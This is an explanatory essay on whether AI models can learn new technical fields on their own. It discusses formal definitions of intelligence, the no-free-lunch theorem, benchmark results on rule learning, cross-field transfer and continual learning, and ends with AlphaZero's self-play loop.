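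The clearest benefits of web search are fresh facts and sources that a reader can check. Search seems to help less when the hard part is combining facts. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared several search tools across a range of models. On 500 questions about recent facts, all five models tested did best with the search tool built into their own service. On 1,000 questions that required combining several facts, search brought only modest gains, which varied by model. This result may understate the value of search, because those questions date from 2018 and draw on Wikipedia, so the models had probably learned many of the answers in training.

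To separate having the right documents from being able to use them, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, took the search engine out altogether. Doctoral students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, they listed the concepts needed to solve it and collected papers that explained those concepts without giving the answer. They also chose distractors, papers on the same topic that were no help. Fourteen models, mostly from 2025, then tried the questions under four conditions. These are the percentages they answered correctly:

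| Given with the question | Average | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9 | 65.8 | 53.2 |
| Relevant papers | 62.9 | 71.4 | 61.1 |
| Relevant papers and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 41.8 |
| List of the concepts needed | 75.4 | 83.8 | 70.6 |

Giving the models exactly the right papers raised their average score by seven points, while giving them a list of the concepts in those papers raised it by almost twenty, so the models were often failing to find or extract what they needed from the papers. With distractors added, which is closer to what a web search returns, twelve of the fourteen models did worse than with no papers at all. Even with the list of concepts, the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Ying and colleagues found that models would often name the right theorem or algorithm but then fail to apply it, falling back on a more familiar method.

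The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The students kept only questions that an earlier model had failed without the list of concepts and had sometimes solved with it, which favours the list. The test also cut the middle out of very long texts, so the passage a model needed may sometimes have been missing. The weakness also varies between models. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, gained from the papers and lost almost nothing to the distractors, and newer models may well do better.

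Documentation helped Qwen3-Max far more on the Cangjie problems, where it could already program and lacked mainly the details of one new language. On the theoretical questions, even the right papers raised its score by only eight points. Those papers often described a procedure that the model then had to carry out.

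## What makes a learner general?

Qwen3-Max could learn a new programming language from its manual, but it gained little from papers that explained what it needed to know to solve a theoretical problem. Whether it counts as a general learner depends on which tasks matter and how much credit it should get for what it already knew. Two well-known definitions of intelligence differ greatly on both questions.

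### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them as it goes. Its universal intelligence is

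Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

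Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It would earn almost the maximum reward at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complicated environment, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with an agent that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. Nine times in ten, it repeats the action that has brought the most reward in the same situation, and otherwise it acts at random. This agent would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. An agent that also remembers the previous turn does better still, and so does one that will give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn.

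There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth.

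*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because the razor is an assumption about the world. An agent that does well in simple environments might do poorly in the ones people care about. Which environments count as simple also depends on the programming language used to describe them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect this to matter little for very capable agents.

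### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed another definition in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

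Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score in a new programming language, one after 20 examples and the other after two million. Chollet's definition ranks the one that needed 20 far higher. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, does not factor in how an agent got its abilities. A programmer could fill an agent with good strategies for thousands of simple environments, and it would score well without having to learn much.

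Chollet's definition is closer to what bootstrapping requires, since a system that bootstraps itself should need less help with each new field. It is hard to apply, however. Qwen3-Max knew Java before it met Cangjie, so it deserves less credit than a system that had never seen a programming language. But nobody has a full list of what a model has learned from much of the web. (Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles reduce this problem by requiring very little prior knowledge.)

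### AIXI, the most general learner

Legg and Hutter's definition does have one advantage, which is that it identifies a best possible agent. Hutter had already described this agent, AIXI, and the definition grew out of that work. On each turn, AIXI would:

1. Consider every computable environment it might be in, starting with the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) for each.
2. Adjust the weights according to how well each environment predicts what has happened so far.
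3. Work out the rewards that every possible course of action would bring in each environment.
4. Take the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by weight.

Hutter proved that AIXI's performance becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent could achieve this. AIXI can still be unlucky, as in a game that Legg and Hutter imagine. A player wins $10 for every "yes" and nothing for "no", but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". Any sensible player would be shot, because "yes" was the better answer in every earlier round.

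Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K*. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity is over a million bits, and print it. That program might be only a few thousand bits long. This is a contradiction, because by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string.

Even if *K* were available, AIXI would have too many futures to consider. With two possible actions and two possible responses each turn, the next 20 turns could go 4^20 ways, or about a trillion. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore use a rough test that runs agents in a sample of environments.

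AIXI learns about its environment but never gets better at learning, because it already has the best method and unlimited computing power. Bootstrapping matters for learners with limited computing power, which might find better ways to use it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for such a learner, is a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was worthwhile.

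### The no-free-lunch theorem

AIXI assumes that simple environments are more likely. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer showed what happens to a learner if no such assumption holds.

Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown function that takes three bits and returns one. There are eight possible inputs and therefore 2^8 = 256 possible functions. The learner sees six inputs with their outputs:

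- 000, 001, 010 and 011 give 0.
- 100 and 101 give 1.

The obvious guess is that the output copies the first bit, so 110 and 111 should both give 1. But exactly four of the 256 functions fit the examples, one for each way of filling in the two missing outputs. The table compares the obvious guess with its opposite:

| True outputs for 110 and 111 | Errors if the learner guesses 1, 1 | Errors if it guesses 0, 0 |
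|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any finite set of inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1, and any training set that omits at least one of them. Averaged equally over all possible labellings, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half on the inputs it hasn't seen. With two unseen inputs, for example, guessing 1, 0 gives the same average error as guessing 0, 1. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with a general-purpose learner that does moderately well on every kind of problem and a specialised one that does very well on a few and worse on the rest, so that both have the same average performance.

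This result does not rule out a general learner, because it depends largely on averaging over all 256 functions. If every function is equally likely, the six known outputs carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In their view, it remains true that no learner can work from data alone. Each needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert's later article, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), makes the compatible point that a learner generalises well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems that actually arise.

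Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take their bias as an input. Someone chooses a set of candidate explanations, and the algorithm finds the best one for the problem. This is a good defence of the algorithms, but a system that needs a person to choose the candidates for every new field still depends on outside help, as R1 depended on McDermott. A general learner needs either one bias that suits many fields or a way to choose its own bias for each field.

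### Why one bias can suit many fields

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a preference for simplicity is such a bias. Almost all possible data is random noise, and fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real datasets are usually far more compressible because they contain patterns. Most of the functions in the no-free-lunch average are therefore unlike the ones that produce real data.

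They then tested whether neural networks share the preference. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks as images, and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. Although the data had no visual structure, the networks found rules that held for new cases. In another test, the language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences that a short formula could produce, and larger versions favoured them more. Even untrained language models, with random weights, showed some of this preference.

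Goldblum and colleagues also found that a system can safely choose its own method. It sets aside some of the data, tries each method on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the part it set aside. The system lost little accuracy even when it had many methods to choose from.

These results show that one kind of learner can do better than chance in many unrelated fields, but they don't show that it will match a method designed for each. A simple explanation can also be hard to find. For example, an encryption program and its key may take up only a few thousand bits, yet the output looks like noise to anyone without the key. So the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem works for patterns that are both simple and discoverable with a realistic amount of compute. Much of science and engineering seems to consist of such patterns, though this is an empirical claim that can't be proved mathematically.

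### How pretraining connects fields

A language model gets much of its bias from pretraining, which works roughly like this:

1. Software splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one.
2. The lists pass through many layers of calculation. In an operation called *attention*, each token's list takes in information from earlier tokens. The list for "cell" therefore ends up different after "the battery's" than after "the plant's".
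3. The model uses the final list to give every possible next token a probability.
4. The training algorithm checks the probability *p* of the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty of −log₂ *p*. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one quarter costs 2.
5. The algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would affect the penalty, then nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces it.

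The process repeats over trillions of tokens from every field with a written literature, using the same weights throughout.

Suppose a pharmacology text says that a drug has a half-life of six hours and that a patient has 80 milligrams in the blood. To predict the amount 12 hours later, the model has to arrive at 20 milligrams. A physics text describes a radioactive sample that decays in the same way, and an electronics text describes a capacitor losing its charge. The model could memorise each example separately, but that would use up many weights and wouldn't help with new numbers. An internal representation of "falls by the same proportion in equal times" reduces prediction error in all three fields, so training on each tends to strengthen it. The model can then use it in a fourth field that it has seen very little of. This is how pretraining can lead to transfer, a gain on tasks other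 than those a system trained on.

Anthropic's researchers found some direct evidence of sharing between languages when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes sentences about the opposite of "small". The model used some of the same internal features in English, French and Chinese.

But training on several fields can also hurt performance. Goldfeder and colleagues describe *negative transfer*, in which two tasks pull the same weights in different directions. Some large models reduce this conflict by sending each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. It is therefore unclear how much a broad model relies on one general method and how much on a large collection of narrow ones. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that self-improvement would be much slower with a collection of narrow methods, because progress in one field would do little for the others.

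### Learning with fixed weights

After training, a model can still learn a new task from its input, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a user tells it that 4 gleps make 12 tors and 7 gleps make 21 tors, then asks how many tors 10 gleps make. A capable model will answer 30, although both units are invented.

The ability comes from pretraining. Glossaries, worked exercises and computer programs all introduce something early and use it later, so a model can predict the later parts well only by learning from the earlier ones. When the model processes the question about gleps, attention brings in information from the two examples. Later layers, which learned arithmetic in training, can use this information to find the ratio of three and apply it to 10. The results are held in temporary values calculated from the input, and the model's weights don't change, so if someone deletes the examples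 and asks again, the model has no information about gleps.

How quickly such a model learns depends on whether pretraining is counted. It needed only two examples to convert gleps into tors, but it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and vastly more than a child needs to learn language. For bootstrapping, the speed of learning after pretraining is more relevant, since the question is what a system can do with abilities it already has.

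In-context learning also relies heavily on those abilities. The models that Ying and colleagues tested often fell back on familiar methods, which suggests that new material in the input doesn't always override them.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists, The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he argued that people are bad at chess compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

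Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation. He said they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

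Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered that humans are neither general nor universal. They are right that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A function of 100 yes-or-no inputs has an output for each of about 10^30 input combinations, and most such functions can't be described much more briefly than by listing every output. No brain or computer could store that list. But nothing can learn these patternless functions, so failing at them is hardly a weakness of human intelligence in particular. Chess is a better example for LeCun because it has short rules and plenty of structure, and people are still much worse at it than machines.

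Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish much either. The computer that ran R1 was approximately a Turing machine too, and with the right program it could have done some chemistry, but somebody had to write that program. A general learner has to find the program itself, from a realistic amount of data and in a reasonable time.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they would measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they object to calling it general. Chollet himself considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Nobody in the dispute denies that people can learn medicine, mathematics or plumbing with the same brain. A system that could do the same across technical fields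 would not need to be universal to bootstrap itself.

Researchers also disagree about facts. LeCun doubts that models which predict one token at a time can reach human-level intelligence, partly because their errors build up. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, an *n*-token answer is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. The second assumption fails for an agent that runs its code, reads the error messages and fixes its mistakes, as Qwen3-Max did with Cangjie. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, Hassabis called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

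How much performance a system loses by covering many fields is also a factual question. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. They accept that methods which make good use of more compute tend to beat those built on human knowledge of a field, but think that such methods still gain from concentrating on one task. AlphaFold is evidence for their view in the case of proteins. The result may be different for fields that have more in common. Mathematics, programming and chip design share a good deal of logic and notation, so a system that learns all three may lose less performance on each, and might even improve.

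## How quickly do today's models master a new technical field?

A model may do well in a technical field because it learned the field in training, because it learns quickly from a manual or from trial and error, or because it carries over skill from another field. The evidence for each is different, and only the last two bear directly on bootstrapping. A model that had learned every existing field in training would be very useful, but people would still have to retrain it whenever a new field appeared.

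### Breadth after training

Researchers measure breadth with benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers. Developers rarely run the same ones, and a score of 60% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, therefore combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

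expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its place on the index.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near that level.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch's software fits capability (*C*), difficulty (*D*) and slope (α) to all the known scores at once. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174.

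The index can use one number to predict a model's scores in programming, mathematics and puzzles because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But this correlation doesn't show that the skills help one another. If a school hires better teachers for every subject, marks in French and biology rise together, even if learning French doesn't help students with biology. AI developers likewise add compute and training data for many fields at once, and the index compares only the finished models. One number also leaves out information. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty can't fit both people and models.

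Results from individual fields better show how broad the models are. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. In October, OpenAI had released 372 results from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It completely solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the 372 were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much theory.

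Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. Programmers usually look for crashes in such libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs, whereas a proof covers all inputs at once, within limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system.

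*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right for an average of under $3 each. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution.

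Chandra and colleagues also ran the test without web search. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so they infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This makes the test a poor measure of learning, because the models already had most of what they needed.

Having the right paper was not always enough, either. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, with web access, used the published formulas unchanged, although these hold only in five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues add that, in their experience, current agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a more tractable one when stuck. They have no measurements of this, but if they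 are right, it is a serious weakness in a system meant to direct its own research.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A test of learning must contain something that was not in the model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, for this purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of the test, describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words, numbers or cultural conventions.

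The designers checked games for novelty using an idea similar to Kolmogorov complexity. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. For each level, the human number of actions is divided by the model's, and the score is roughly the square of that ratio. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The foundation describes every game as solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it.

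When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The later scores depend heavily on the harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter. The standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each action, except for any notes the model wrote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, this is why an earlier OpenAI model scored just 7.8%. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

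GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both setups, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what information it could retain. Much apparent slow learning may therefore be due to lost information, and a better harness can fix some of that without retraining.

Recordings of GPT-6 Astra's games partly show how it learned. It used a compact notation of its own to record the rules it had worked out, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans. In another setup, where it could also run code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened. In the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the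 human testers earned around $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

Some of the rise since March could come from practice. The foundation thinks developers trained models on puzzles like those in its first two tests, intentionally or not. Gemini 3, for example, used the right number for each colour in a puzzle although its instructions didn't say which number stood for which colour. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games from which a developer could generate thousands of similar ones. But the private games use different mechanics by design, so practice alone probably doesn't explain scores near 100%.

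The more important limit is that a game with fixed rules and a definite ending is much smaller than a technical field. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Still, the result shows that a model can work out unstated rules from very little experience, which the March models almost never did.

### Learning a subject from text

An early test of whether a model can learn a new field by reading about it used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored translations out of 100 by how closely the sequences of letters matched a reference translation. Claude 2, the best model, scored 44.7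 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A member of the team who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024), separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated examples and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. The models made little use of the rules, which is a problem if the material to be learned is mostly rules.

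*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more technical material. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or altered scientific definitions. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on the documents. Without the documents, models solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, the ten models tested solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

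In one task, the document was a manual for a delivery drone fleet, and a user asked to send dangerous cargo immediately using a command to override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly objected that the manual contained no such command. But the alternative it wrote omitted the airspace request that the manual requires and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

Each task has about 17 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any of them counts as a failure. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about a quarter of the tasks (0.92^17 ≈ 0.24). A score of 23.7% is therefore compatible with mostly correct answers, though a missing step would still matter to someone relying on the drone instructions.

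The scores for each type of task may be more informative than the overall score. Each of the ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying legal rules and regulations, but most solved fewer than 15% of those that involved a new mathematical system. On average, the models solved 11.8% of the tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulation. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

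All of these models date from 2025, before the large improvement on ARC-AGI-3, so current models may do far better. The test still shows that a model can have broad knowledge without learning quickly. Models of that generation could answer difficult questions in most sciences, yet often failed to use a document they were given.

### Transfer between fields

The most direct way to measure transfer is to test a model in one field before and after training it in another. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with seven billion weights on about 5,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition more than doubled, though from a low base, and its score on an easier one rose by 38%.

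Getting better at one field doesn't automatically make a model better at others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. To find out why, the researchers trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, and found that the training method made a difference. With reinforcement learning, the gains carried over well to other fields. When the model instead learned to imitate written solutions, it often lost some of its general abilities.

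How much a model gains from training in other fields also depends on the field being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables of data. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training from other fields, while logic, simulation and tables mostly needed training of their own. Cheng and colleagues connect this to pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. This is discouraging for bootstrapping, because a system most needs transfer in the fields its pretraining barely covered.

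Such gains may not count as learning at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards went to correct answers. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model could already do. Other model families gained much less from random rewards. A model that improves at mathematics after training on logic puzzles may likewise have learned nothing useful for mathematics from the puzzles. A transfer study needs a comparison with random rewards to rule this out.

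These were fairly small models by current standards, and the evidence for the strongest models of 2026 is more anecdotal. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer was stunned to find the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". A general method should make such transfer possible. But both problems are in mathematics, and Sauer had already published the trick, so the model had to recognise where it would work but didn't have to invent it.

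Strategies that people write into a harness can transfer badly. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of its games, then tried them on others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

### Where progress is slower

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures, using data up to the spring. Progress had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on an index of mathematics tests, and on the length of the software tasks that agents can complete. The trend for models that reason at length before answering was two to three times as steep as for earlier models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its whole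 history best.

WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets, which is closer to AI research than most benchmarks. Models get five attempts and no outside tools. They kept improving on WeirdML after reasoning models arrived, but no faster than before. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on getting models to work under such tight limits. It also warns that a change of pace would be hard to detect with only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to fields without such checks.

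Fields that require physical work pose a further difficulty. All the tests described so far, including those about physics, run on a computer. An agent learning a programming language can try something, read the error message and try again within seconds, but an agent learning to grow cells might wait a week for each result, and the culture might die for reasons unrelated to the agent's plan. At that rate, 50 consecutive attempts would take about a year. Running many experiments in parallel shortens the wait, but somebody has to provide the equipment and the people or robots to do the work. Models may know the published theory of such fields very well and still be slow to acquire the practical skill.

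### Keeping what the model has learned

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that has mastered a game or a manual has to start again in the next session unless something stores what it learned. Bootstrapping across many fields needs some form of *continual learning*, in which a system keeps building on its experience without losing what it already knew.

A model can store what it learns as text. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a method where a model studies an unfamiliar document and writes a short file of skills for using it. The harness then places this file at the start of later inputs. People can easily read and correct the file, but it helps only if the model records the right things, and another test suggests this is difficult.

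*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on several series of related problems, each with something hidden to learn. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names and inconsistent formats. Once the agent learns that one table gives prices in cents and the others in dollars, it should need fewer queries. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, so some of what the agent has learned is out of date.

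To separate learning from existing ability, they also ran each agent on every problem with its memory wiped. Suppose an agent scores 40% that way and 55% when it can remember earlier problems. Its gain is 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%. The best gain across six fields was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its input. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad. With GPT-5.4, one system designed to manage memories matched the plain history at about 20%, while another gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. Agents often kept relying on early conclusions after the evidence had changed. They learned almost nothing in poker, in adapting to a codebase or in drawing conclusions across medical studies.

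Keeping the whole history worked best, but these series had at most 90 problems. A system that learned new fields for years would accumulate far more history than any model can take in at once, and would have to condense it or move it into the weights.

Asawa and colleagues did not test changes to the weights, which carry a different risk. When a network learns something new, it can overwrite what it knew, a problem that researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results:

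1. An old task requires the inputs 1 and 1 to give 2. Training finds *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1.
2. A new task requires the inputs 1 and 0 to give 3. The second input is zero, so *w*₂ has no effect on the error, and training changes only *w*₁, to 3.
3. On the old task, the model now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The weights 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but the training algorithm can't identify them from the new task alone. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. This works, but it requires storing or recreating a sample of everything the model has learned, and training takes longer as the sample grows.

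Updating fewer weights can also reduce forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for each token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights, and it learned the new facts equally well. But they taught it only facts, and results on the drone manual and the new mathematical systems in CL-bench suggest that models have more trouble with procedures.

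## Can a model produce its own training signal?

Most of the models in these experiments learned from puzzles, manuals and facts that people had prepared. A system that bootstraps itself across many fields would need to find its own problems and judge its own answers, at least sometimes. AlphaZero did this for board games in 2017, starting from random play.

### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out its loop in more detail:

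1. A neural network takes in a position. It gives every possible move a probability and gives the position a value, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations of how the game might go on. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
3. AlphaZero chooses a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides until the game ends.
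4. The rules of the game determine who won.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the actual results. The updated network then plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins and devotes 400 of its 800 simulations to it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 50%. In the next similar position, the search starts with a higher probability for the sacrifice, so it can devote more simulations to the moves that follow.

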